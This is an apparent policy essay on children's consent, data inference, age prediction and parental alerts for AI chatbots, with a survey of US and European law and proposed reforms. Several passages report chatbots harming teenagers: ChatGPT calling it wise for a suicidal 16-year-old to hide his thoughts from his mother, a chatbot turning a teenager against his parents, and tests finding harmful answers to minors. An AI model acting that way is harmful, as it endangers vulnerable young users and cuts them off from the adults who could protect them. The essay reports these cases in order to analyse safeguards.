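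Conversations about mental health reveal even more. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 such conversations, and its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time. It was somewhat more accurate on demographic and socioeconomic facts than on mental health. However, the conversations were synthetic, and the clues in real ones may be less clear.

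The best evidence about teenagers comes from *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026). Eighty adolescents from a larger study of depression and suicide risk donated their private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires about their experiences and feelings over the past month. The researchers then tested how well ten models could predict the questionnaire answers from that month's messages.

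The models had some success predicting experiences that show up in conversation. With the best method of searching the messages, their predictions correlated at 0.38 with how often teenagers said they had discussed mental health problems online, 0.31 with discrimination and 0.27 with bad experiences with peers. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than chance.) On the other five questionnaires, which covered topics such as sleep, belonging and support from friends, the correlations ranged from slightly above zero to negative. The models often inferred from kind messages that a teenager felt supported when the teenager had reported otherwise. Many of the predicted scores were close to the real ones, but only because the models predicted scores near the middle for everyone, and the predictions did not distinguish the teenagers who were worse off.

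A profile of a child is therefore likely to mix fairly good guesses about who she is with poor guesses about how she feels. A decision about whether to call her mother is more likely to depend on the poor guesses.

Ding and colleagues had a review board's approval, and each participant under 18 had assented and had permission from a parent or guardian. No researcher read the messages, and the models ran inside a secure system. But the 80 participants had written less than a third of the 2.4 million messages. Almost 8,000 people who had not joined the study had written the rest.

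### What a parent can't foresee

A parent could read every message a child has sent and still not know what a model would infer from them. In *Beyond PII* (2025), 240 Americans judged what an AI could infer from short texts. They did only slightly better than chance, and when they rewrote the texts to block the inference, they succeeded 28 percent of the time. A parent setting up an account has even less to go on, because the child's conversations are not there to read.

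The problem also grows with use. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that what a model can infer about someone accumulates over repeated interactions, so a remark that reveals nothing in September may support an inference in April when combined with later remarks. The company may also run a better model over the old transcripts. The father's permission would then cover conclusions that nobody could have drawn when he gave it, even though the child has said nothing new.

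People often draw conclusions about children without permission. A teacher who notices that a boy is tired and has stopped bringing lunch doesn't need a consent form to worry about him, and she will probably talk to him before she decides anything. An AI system could instead score 30 million children a night and keep the scores for strangers to buy.

Parents can still consent to some kinds of inference and not others. A mother might let an AI tutor estimate her son's reading level but not his health or mood. Her choice is effective only if the company actually keeps these inferences separate, which she can't check. Showing the boy what the system has concluded and letting him correct it would also help, although reading that he is "probably depressed" could itself harm him.

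A service could often just ask a child about her feelings instead of inferring them. A girl's own answer about whether she feels supported by her friends would be more reliable than an inference from any of the ten models. Asking also gives her a chance to refuse, which she doesn't have when a service makes the inference without her knowledge.

### COPPA on inferred data

When the Federal Trade Commission revised the COPPA rule in 2025, it considered whether inferences about a child are personal information. A consumer group wanted the rule to cover them so that parents could find out what a company had assumed and delete it. Industry groups wanted the agency to confirm that the rule did not cover them. The agency kept its existing definition of personal information. It acknowledged that inferred data can be sensitive, but reasoned that COPPA regulates only what a company collects from a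 child, so data inferred from other sources falls outside the law. A company therefore doesn't need consent under COPPA to guess a girl's family income from her neighborhood or her mother's purchases.

That leaves out the most important case for chatbots, in which the company infers something from the child's own messages. Her parents could argue that the inference is only her words in another form. The company could answer that it collected only the words from her and made the inference itself. If the company is right, parents who ask to see what it has collected may get the transcript without the profile. They could still refuse further use of the messages.

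The rule's ban on profiles applies only to services that use a particular exception to parental consent. Under that exception, a service may collect an identifier such as a device number without asking a parent if it needs the number only for its internal operations, which include remembering a user's settings. It may not use the number for behavioral advertising or "to amass a profile on a specific individual". The ban does not apply to a company that has a parent's consent, and a chatbot that stores messages under a child's account collects too much information to use the exception.

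A group of state attorneys general asked the agency to tighten the exception so that it covered personalization users choose for themselves, such as the layout of a page, but not personalization based on what a child searches for, buys or watches. The agency declined because commenters persuaded it that the distinction was unclear and that children can benefit from a service that adapts to them. It did not explain when adapting to a child becomes amassing a profile.

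### Europe's rules on profiling minors

European law is clearer that an inference about someone is that person's data. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their health, interests or behavior. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and in 2022 it held that data which indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation count as sensitive. On that reasoning, a European girl could ask the company to show her the note about her eating disorder and the messages behind it, and to correct the note. The note would also be health data, so the company would usually need explicit consent. If she is too young to give it, a parent would have to consent without knowing what the system will infer.

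The GDPR does not ban profiling children, but it restricts fully automated decisions that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way. Its preamble says such decisions should not concern a child. European regulators read this as a strong recommendation with exceptions, for example to protect a child's welfare. Choosing easier fraction problems for a boy would hardly count as a serious decision.

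The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, and a parent can't waive this ban. But it covers only ads, and only platforms that spread users' content to the public, so a chatbot that answers each user privately may fall outside it. Under the Act, platforms also don't have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. Without that provision, the ban could have given them a reason to profile every user.

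### Profiling everyone to find the children

Parental consent usually comes before a company studies a child's behavior. With age prediction, the company studies the behavior of all its users to find out which ones are children, so it can't know beforehand whose parents to ask.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model considers how long an account has existed, the times of day when someone uses it, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person talks about. The system can override the birth date a user gave, and it chooses the teen version when it is unsure. A user who doesn't want OpenAI to predict her age can email an objection or, where the option is available, prove her age with a selfie or a government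 ID. Proving her age is quicker, but it requires her to hand over other personal data, although the ID goes to an outside company, Persona, which deletes it within seven days.

OpenAI's system estimates whether a user is under 18. If it flags an 11-year-old, the child gets a version with added protections made for users aged 13 to 17, but the process OpenAI describes doesn't include contacting a parent or asking for permission. Estimating whether a user is under 13 might give the company the actual knowledge that triggers COPPA's duties, so it has little reason to do so.

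Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* describes how the company uses AI to remove children under 13 from its services and move people it believes are teenagers into restricted accounts. The AI also scans photos and videos that users have already posted for visual clues to their age, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*. Meta later corrected its announcement to say that the system does not use biometric data. Meta now has legal reasons to continue these efforts, because the part of its $18 billion child safety settlement on establishing users' ages is as detailed as any other, as Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

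Other ways of checking age don't use the child's conversations. Some US states now require app stores to check users' ages and pass them on to developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the company uses this information to keep people under 18 out of its Claude app. Under the FTC's rule, age information from a reliable third party doesn't count as information collected from a child, which favors this approach. Selfies do count, and in 2025 the agency added no exception for photographs used to estimate age. In February 2026, it said it would not enforce the rule against certain services that collect information solely to check ages, if they meet conditions that include deleting it promptly.

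*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a system can tell a child from an adult by text alone. The team built 8,328 synthetic conversations in Chinese and tested its method on 1,665 in which nobody stated an age or a school grade. The adults were designed to be hard to tell from minors, such as university students with exams and family troubles. The system found 90 percent of the minors, and 94 percent of the speakers it flagged were minors. Fifty adults who read 40 of the conversations, chosen to include many difficult ones, were right 73 percent of the time.

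A common mistake is attaching a clue to the wrong person. A mother asking for help with her son's homework might mention his fourth-grade teacher, and so might the son. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the system link every important clue to a quotation from the speaker. They also added a separate step that decides whether to guess at all, because running the check whenever someone mentions school would profile people for no good reason.

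Even a fairly accurate system makes many mistakes when most users are adults. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has one million users, 10 percent of them minors, and its system flags 90 percent of the minors and 5 percent of the adults.

| Invented example | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |

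One in three of the people the classifier flags is an adult. Its error rates are close to those in the Chinese experiment, where only about one flag in 16 was wrong, but half of the speakers in that experiment were minors. Here adults outnumber minors by nine to one, so misclassifying even a small share of them produces many wrong flags. The company could set a stricter threshold to flag fewer adults, but it would then miss more children.

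The 45,000 adults lose some features until they prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in ChatGPT's teen mode and thought that proving their age to leave it invaded their privacy. The 10,000 missed minors are worse off, because the company has analyzed their behavior and then given them the adult service. On ChatGPT, that service can include ads that OpenAI doesn't show to users it thinks are under 18.

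OpenAI's system has had a similar error rate. It at times classified about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The Decoder article puts the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would have been classified as adults.

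A strict check could also send children elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) warns that restrictions may push them toward foreign services, or toward models with fewer safeguards that they can run on their own computers.

Still, a company that never checks conversations for signs of age will treat every child who enters a false birth date as an adult. Age prediction is easier to defend if the company uses those signs only to predict age and keeps only the result. A ban on profiling minors, one of the proposed alternatives to consent, would need an exception for age prediction. Zhang and colleagues say that a prediction like theirs should not be the sole basis for a high-stakes automatic action, and that people in doubtful cases should be able to reach a human reviewer and appeal.

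### Safety flags and incidental findings

Medical researchers have long had to deal with incidental findings, which may matter to a participant but lie outside the purpose of the study. For example, when they scan a healthy child's brain to study how it develops, they sometimes see a cyst or a tumor. In a 2021 paper on 11,679 American children aged 9 and 10, Yi Li and colleagues reported that about 21 percent of the scans showed something unusual, but fewer than 4 percent of the children needed a referral to a doctor.

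A good protocol specifies beforehand who will read the scans, how serious a finding must be to be reported, and who will tell the family. The consent form explains this to the parents. In 2013, a US presidential commission on bioethics recommended this kind of planning for research, medical care and commercial testing. The plan can also include decisions not to tell. Guidelines on genetic testing generally advise against testing a child for diseases that begin in adulthood and can't be prevented by acting earlier, so that she can decide later whether she wants to know. Feinberg's right to an open future supports the same restraint.

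A company whose chatbot flags a risk of suicide is in a similar position. The girl came for help with fractions, and the system now has information about her that she may not have meant to give. The comparison is imperfect because the company was looking for signs of risk. The presidential commission used the term "secondary findings" for results that researchers deliberately seek alongside their main purpose, and a company has even less excuse for having no plan for those. OpenAI, for example, said in August 2026 that it was adding notifications about eating disorders to the alerts it sends to linked parents.

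Confirming a flag is also harder. A doctor can order a second scan, but no comparable test can settle the meaning of a sentence such as "I just want it to stop", which may be about homework. A false alarm could frighten a family and teach a child not to confide in anyone. The lack of an alert is not reliable evidence of safety either. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that Common Sense Media testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm or hid an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert. A mother who has heard that the service monitors for danger may take the lack of an alert as good news.

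A protocol for safety flags would list the risks the system looks for and the evidence it needs before a person reviews a conversation. It would specify whom the reviewer may tell, how much of the child's own wording they may pass on, and whom to tell instead if the child is afraid of her parents. It would also require the company to delete flags the reviewer rejects and not to sell the rest or use them for advertising. Character.AI stored its risk scores with users' chats, so a false alarm about a 14-year-old could have stayed in her record for years.

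Parents and children could consent to a protocol like this because they would only have to understand what happens if the system finds something, not predict what it will find. A 12-year-old could follow most of the explanation in a ten-minute conversation. An independent board would still have to judge whether the system is accurate enough to use on children.

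## When should a teenager decide without a parent?

Asking a parent usually protects a child, but it can also stop a child from getting help. Suppose a 15-year-old boy thinks he is gay and expects his father to throw him out if he finds out. The boy won't ask his father for permission to see a counselor, take part in a survey of gay teenagers or talk to a chatbot about his sexuality. Medicine and research already make exceptions for teenagers in his position.

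### Treatment without a parent

In 1980, the British government advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five daughters, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. In 1985, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman wrote that a parent's right to decide ends once the child understands enough to make up her own mind about the matter. English doctors call such a child "Gillick competent". They judge competence separately for each decision, so a 14-year-old may be able to consent to a vaccination but not to heart surgery.

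Lord Fraser, another judge in the majority, set conditions that doctors still use when a girl asks for contraception. The girl must understand the advice, and the doctor must try to persuade her to tell her parents. If she refuses, the doctor may go ahead only if she is likely to have sex anyway, her health would probably suffer without the treatment, and her best interests require it.

Later rulings gave less weight to a teenager's refusal. In 1992, the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat a 16-year-old girl with anorexia against her wishes. A judge can therefore override an English teenager who refuses treatment, even though she can consent to it on her own. A child's refusal usually carries more weight in research, because staying out of a study rarely harms the child.

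Courts in some US states let "mature minors" consent to ordinary treatment if they understand it. Tennessee's supreme court adopted the idea in 1987, in a case about a 17-year-old who had seen an osteopath about her back without telling her parents. A 2024 state law made parental consent the general rule again. Minor-consent laws, which apply to particular services, are more common. Nearly every state lets at least some minors consent to treatment for sexually transmitted infections, and many do the same for drug problems or counseling.

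Legislators passed these laws because they feared that teenagers would go untreated if their parents had to know, not because they thought a 15-year-old understands gonorrhea better than a broken arm. For a 2002 article in *JAMA*, Diane Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking contraception. Some might have come anyway, but even a much smaller drop would leave many infections untreated.

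California lets children aged 12 and over consent to outpatient counseling if the therapist considers them mature enough. The therapist must involve a parent unless he or she decides, after talking to the child, that this would be inappropriate.

### Research without a parent

Under section 408(c) of Subpart D, a review board can waive parental permission when it is "not a reasonable requirement to protect the subjects". The regulation's example is neglected or abused children. A father who beats his son should not be able to veto the boy's part in a study of abuse, and even asking the father could put the boy in danger. The board must replace the parent's permission with another protection that suits the risks of the study and the children's maturity. For example, it might have a nurse or social worker from outside the research team check that each child understands the study and feels free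 to refuse. The waiver must also comply with state law. The FDA left this provision out of its own rules, so most drug trials cannot use it.

Researchers sometimes don't need a waiver of parental permission. A 16-year-old who can consent to an HIV test under state law may not count as a child under Subpart D in a study of that test.

Kathryn Macapagal and colleagues reported in 2017 on 74 lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers, aged 14 to 17, who had answered an online survey about sex. Most said they would not have taken part if the researchers had required a parent's permission. Many had not come out to their parents, and one objected, "I won't out myself just to do a survey", which the article uses in its title. Requiring permission would also have distorted the results. The teenagers who remained would mostly have had accepting parents, so researchers could have overestimated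 how much support gay teenagers get at home.

### Consent from both at 12

Dutch interviews by Hein and colleagues suggested that most children can make a competent decision about research by about age 11 or 12. The researchers proposed that both the child and a parent should consent from the age of 12 until the child can decide alone, each with their own information sheet and consent form. For children between 10 and 12, they suggested assessing competence case by case.

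Requiring consent from both parent and child differs from parental permission with child assent because the child's signature would have the same standing as the parent's. The parent would still sign because even a competent 12-year-old needs an adult to provide guidance and set limits. A child may think clearly about a study but handle unexpected events badly, such as a problem on the way to the hospital.

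Age limits for medical decisions differ more between countries than children do. Hein and colleagues reported in 2015 that the age was 12 in the Netherlands and 15 in Denmark, while Switzerland and most Canadian provinces judged each child individually. They also cite evidence that doctors and researchers tend to find a child competent when they agree with the child's choice, so individual judgment may be less fair than it sounds. An AI company that assessed whether a teenager was competent to share her data would have a financial reason to decide that she was.

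Dual consent suits families who can discuss the decision. Dutch evaluations found that disagreement between parents and children was not a concern in practice. In exceptional cases, Dutch law lets a doctor follow a competent child's decision over a parent's objection to prevent serious harm. But the boy who is afraid of his father wouldn't ask for consent, so there would be no disagreement to resolve.

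### A chatbot is not a doctor

Teenagers ask chatbots about sex, abuse and depression for some of the same reasons they go to a clinic alone. But the case for letting them ask a chatbot is weaker, because it lacks a doctor's training and professional duties. Lord Fraser expected the doctor to encourage the girl to tell her parents. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* describes a chatbot doing the opposite with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. When he wondered whether to confide in his mother, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to keep his suicidal thoughts from her. OpenAI's software had flagged more than 300 of his messages for self-harm, but according to his family's lawsuit, nobody alerted his parents.

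The institute, a conservative think tank, uses this and similar cases to argue for custodial accounts, which would link a minor's account to a parent's by default. The parent would choose how closely to watch it, from occasional summaries to detailed monitoring. One family could allow questions about sex education while another limited the chatbot to math. Custodial accounts would have helped parents like those of an autistic Texas teenager. According to their lawsuit, they spent months trying to explain his weight loss and anger before they discovered that a chatbot was turning him against them.

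The proposal assumes that the parent is safe to tell. The institute also wants companies to alert parents to words such as "depressed", "anxiety" and "sex". If a girl told a chatbot that her stepfather was sexually abusing her, the alert could go to the home where he lives. The institute proposes no exception for such cases. A list of words would also flag a biology assignment, and a parent who got such alerts every week might stop reading them.

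The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, takes a more gradual approach. It requires governments to respect parents' right to guide a child in a manner consistent with "the evolving capacities of the child", so a parent should have less say over a 16-year-old than over a six-year-old. In 2021, the UN committee that monitors the convention said that children should be able to use online counseling and preventive services without a parent's consent, and that these services should meet high privacy standards. The preamble to the EU's GDPR makes a similar exception. This exception clearly suits a helpline where trained counselors answer messages. The case for extending it to a general-purpose chatbot is much weaker, because the company accepts few of a counselor's duties and may train on what the child says.

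### The CHATBOT Act

Senators from both parties introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026. It would require companies to notify a parent and get verifiable consent before anyone under 18 could open a chatbot account, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act*. Children under 13 would need a "family account", which lets a parent monitor use, limit time and memory, and turn off rewards and notifications. Family accounts would be optional for teenagers, but those without one would have to use the most protective settings. The bill as introduced would have given parents with a family account a full record of the conversations, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*.

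A mother could therefore approve her 16-year-old's account without ever reading what is in it. This does little for the boy who is afraid of his father, because he would have to ask a parent before opening an account. The summary lists no exception like section 408(c) for teenagers whose parents are the problem.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the government would make a decision that belongs to families. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate". The sponsors could answer that parents would be free to adjust a family account. But a father who thinks his 17-year-old can sign up for a homework tool on her own would still have to prove that he is her father. *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, adds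 that companies would have to verify users' ages and so collect more sensitive data.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on August 5 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The committee amended the text before passing it by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). The next step is a vote in the full Senate.

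Consent involves separate decisions about whether the boy may ask his question, whether his father may read it and whether the company may train on it, though both sides of this argument tend to treat them as one. Medicine's exceptions support letting him ask and keeping the answer private, because otherwise he might get no help. They don't support letting him agree on his own to training on his messages, since he can get an answer without it. A company could therefore let older teenagers use a limited service without a parent's consent, if it did not save or train on those conversations. For training, Hein and colleagues' rule that both the teenager and a parent must agree would work well.

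### What parents and teenagers want

Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*. They showed the parents up to 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot and asked what they would want to know. In one exchange, a child asked how to start a small fire in his room without getting caught. In another, a child told the chatbot "I love you." Twenty parents wanted an alert when something worrying came up, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries, with many wanting more than one of these.

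Parents' preferences depended more on the child than on the subject of the chat. Those with older children asked for transcripts less often, and some expected to monitor less so that a teenager could seek help on a sensitive matter without fearing that a parent would read it. Others thought that safety should come before privacy. Several wanted the chatbot to suggest a helpline or school counselor, because some children hesitate to go to a parent. However, none of the 12 exchanges involved a child complaining about a parent, and parents may be less inclined to want transcripts of those conversations.

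Driscoll and colleagues did not interview children, and some of the best evidence on what children think of monitoring is older and concerns phones. In 2018, Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues analyzed 736 reviews of parental control apps posted by children and teenagers, and 76 percent of the reviews gave the app one star out of five. Many young reviewers said the apps invaded their privacy and damaged their relationship with their parents, though some liked apps that helped them manage their own time or kept them safe. Angry users are more likely to write reviews, so the figure overstates the hostility, but some teenagers in the research on health AI had a similar concern that a system would pass sensitive information to their parents.

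Driscoll and colleagues suggest making privacy the default and giving parents more access only for a stated purpose and a limited time. For example, after an alert, a mother might check on her son and, with his knowledge, watch his chats more closely for a few weeks. Her access would end once the worry had passed.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI's policy is close to what most of those parents wanted. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents cannot read a teenager's chats by default. When the company alerts a linked parent to possible self-harm, it shares only what the parent or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. In July 2026, it began telling linked parents when it bans a teenager over violent threats or acts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

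According to the security company Bitdefender, a parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, which resembles dual consent. A teenager who doesn't want alerts sent can therefore decline to link accounts, and a parent who has never heard of the feature won't receive any.

Published tests suggest that alerts often fail even when the accounts are linked. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the Common Sense Media test that Fowler reported, in which even explicit talk of suicidal thoughts triggered no alert on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the test's findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

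Waiting for a pattern should produce fewer false alarms than reacting to one sentence. It also resembles the approach of the experts in Yu and colleagues' study, who looked at how often a young person returned to self-harm. But a girl who opens an account during a crisis has no history for the system to consider.

*Safety Not Found*, a November 2026 report by the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Harm, describes a second test that found similar failures. It is the source of the four linked accounts that Brinsa described. The researchers posed as 13-year-olds and judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 initial answers (41 percent) harmful. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT failed to notify parents of an apparent crisis in almost all cases. This is compatible with Brinsa's account that two of the four parents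 received no warning, since a parent could have received one alert and still not been notified in many other cases. Both groups used invented teenagers, so neither test can show how often OpenAI fails to alert the parents of a real teenager in crisis.

More sensitive software would catch more emergencies, but it would also send more alerts to parents who are part of the problem. If the boy writes that he would rather die than let his father find out he is gay, telling the father that his son may be in danger could save the boy's life, but telling him why could lead him to throw the boy out. OpenAI's rule about sharing only what is necessary should keep the reason out of the message if the reviewer applies it carefully, but a frightened father will still ask his son what is wrong. A therapist in California would talk to the boy before deciding whether to involve his father. A chatbot could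 at least ask him which adult he trusts, so that a reviewer could contact that person first unless the danger was too immediate to wait.

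## What could protect children where consent falls short?

A mother can decide whether her son may use an AI tutor, but a better explanation won't let her inspect the company's security or test whether its model has memorized his messages. Several proposals therefore try to protect children whether or not their families understand the service. Some would forbid certain uses of children's data, some would make companies responsible for acting in a child's interests, and a few would have outsiders examine a product.

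### Forbidding some uses

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the *Youth AI Privacy Act* in March 2026. As introduced, the bill would bar a company that knows a chatbot user is under 18 from showing that user ads, profiling them or training models on their personal data. A parent could not waive these bans. The training ban has an exception for finding and fixing risks of harm to users. The chatbot could personalize its replies only with data from the current session, and only for a period set by the FTC. According to Markey's summary of the bill, the restrictions are meant to change companies' "core financial incentives" as well as protect privacy.

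The bill would close several gaps in COPPA. It covers teenagers, counts inferences as personal data, and treats a company's own training the same way as training by an outside developer. It would also apply when circumstances clearly imply that a user is a minor, such as when the user has asked about fourth-grade homework for months.

Markey brought a revised text to the Senate Commerce Committee on August 5. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute (as modified again)* (2026) replaced the FTC's role with fixed limits. A session would end 12 hours after the child's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first. A parent who received an explanation of the risks and gave verifiable consent could extend the session to at most 30 days. The company could not make the extension a condition of using the chatbot, but it would not need the child's agreement, even if the child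 was 17.

The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted parents to be able to choose a period longer than 30 days. According to Liu, he argued that a long memory could help with activities such as learning a language, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory would put children at risk. Casper (2026), in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, reports that Markey warned against "effectively having a permanent memory for minors". LaCasse, in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, reports that Cruz's amendment passed by 15 votes to 13 and removed both the 30-day limit and a clause on automatic deletion. Casper wrote that the limit survived, but the Senate Commerce Committee's record lists the amendment among those adopted, so LaCasse is probably right.

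The committee then approved the bill by voice vote. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill, says in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the committee also removed parents' right to sue companies, which was in the original text. The bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) lists the committee's vote as the last action. The bill still has to pass the full Senate and the House.

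The main objection to bans like these is that they also stop things families might reasonably want. Under the default limits, the boy whose father has died would have to tell the chatbot about the death again the following week. A mother whose son stutters might want the company to train its speech recognition on his recordings, but the bill would forbid it unless misunderstanding him counted as a risk of harm.

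The August 5 substitute's limit on personalization could even make a chatbot less safe, because it has no safety exception. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from using a girl's mention of self-harm the week before to answer her more carefully. The company could still search her old messages for signs of danger, but a lasting record of her moods might count as profiling, and the ban on profiling has no safety exception either.

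But review boards also refuse studies that some parents would allow, and a ban is easiest to defend where the child gains almost nothing, as with advertising and general training. The case for limiting memory is weaker, though families could partly get around the limit. A tutor could list the child's mistakes at the end of a session for the child to paste into the next one, so the family would keep the record instead of the company. This would be clumsy for an eight-year-old, and it wouldn't help the boy who stutters. Congress could fix the safety problem with a narrow exception.

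Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Daly (2026) objects in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* that privacy rules for children alone would require companies to collect more data. Companies that face penalties for missing obvious signs that a user is a child do have a reason to look for them. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by protecting everyone. If companies needed every user's active agreement before training on their chats, they would have less need to find out who was 15. Liu reported that a group of civil rights organizations similarly criticized the committee's bills for setting no enforceable federal rules on personal data for all ages.

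### Giving the company duties

Under the UK's Children's Code, companies should make the child's best interests a primary consideration when they design a service. The Code includes this duty because, unlike a ban, it can cover uses that lawmakers didn't foresee.

Engineers need specific instructions for protecting children's privacy. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) uses American, European and Canadian privacy law to set out what developers should do when collecting data, training the model, running the service and checking it afterwards. It also recommends regular impact assessments like those the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data.

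Addae and colleagues' main example is a homework tutor for children under 13. A parent verifies their identity, for instance with a small card payment, and decides separately about each use of the child's data. By default, the tutor keeps no memory between sessions, and the company doesn't train on the child's messages unless a parent turns training on. The system labels data with the purpose it was collected for, so that the company doesn't later use a message about fractions for advertising. The tutor also avoids acting like a person or asking questions that can draw out personal details, such as "What do you feel like right now?"

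With this design, the tutor would have forgotten the 12-year-old's remark about her parents' quarrels long before April, so it couldn't have brought them up in front of her father. But the parents' dashboard shows safety alerts and the topics a child has discussed. If it listed "family arguments" one evening in November, her father would learn almost as much as he would from the transcript. Under the framework, companies should also explain their use of data to children, but parents make the decisions.

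Addae and colleagues have not tested the framework in a working product, and they acknowledge several problems. A filter may miss clues such as "the park near grandma's house". Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to hide any one child's contribution, can make the model less accurate. Keeping no memory of past sessions can make abuse harder to investigate. A small developer may not be able to afford all the measures, and has little influence over a large company whose model it rents.

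Even a well-funded company judges its own work, and it may decide that its most profitable design is also good for children. A fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, would give it less room to do so. In a 2016 article, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that some companies should owe a similar duty to the people whose data they hold, because those people depend on them and can't check what they do. A company with this duty could not use a girl's worries about her weight to sell her diet products, even if her parents had accepted its terms. Parents could then rely on the company a little more like they rely on a school counselor.

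Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company can hardly be loyal to its users when its directors owe loyalty to shareholders and it makes its money by exploiting the users' data. Balkin answered that the law can put users first, as it already makes companies obey other rules that cost shareholders money. The objection is still serious for a chatbot that depends on advertising, so a fiduciary duty would work better alongside a ban on advertising to children. The law would also have to specify that the company owes loyalty to the child, not to the parent who pays for the account.

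The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that broad duties are too vague. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) warns that a general duty to prevent harm would lead companies to avoid lawsuits by restricting conversations about suicide, eating disorders and sexuality, including helpful ones. The House left such a duty out of a child safety package it passed 267 to 117 in June, although senators call the duty essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026).

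ITIF's objection is weaker against a duty that covers only data, because a company can avoid using a girl's messages against her without deciding which subjects she may discuss.

### Independent review before launch

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds to find out whether happier or sadder posts affected what they wrote. Anyone who used the site in English was eligible, which would include teenagers, and nobody asked their parents. Cornell University, which employed one of the researchers, concluded that its review board didn't need to examine the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

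In 2013, before the study became public, the law professor Ryan Calo had proposed that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", internal committees that would apply the principles of research ethics to studies of their customers. The case for such boards is stronger when the customers are too young to consent, though Calo's proposal was not specifically about children.

Recent American proposals rely more on audits and testing. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026. It would require independent audits of AI chatbots and ban advertising targeted at children, according to the U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (2026) and Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). ITIF also describes a House bill, the People-First Chatbot Act, whose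 sponsors want chatbots to undergo safety assessments.

Utah's law on mental health chatbots comes closer to the work of a review board. According to ITIF, which supports this part of the law, it calls for licensed therapists to help develop and review a chatbot, and for tests to ensure that the chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional. A therapist can point out a reply that breaks no written rule but would be bad for a frightened 13-year-old, which an auditor with a checklist might miss.

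Some protective work would need review too. Addae and colleagues suggest experiments to find which chatbot responses lead users to reveal more, so that developers can remove those responses before release. If a company ran these experiments on children, it would learn how to get secrets out of them. An outside board should check that the company used the results only to make the product safer.

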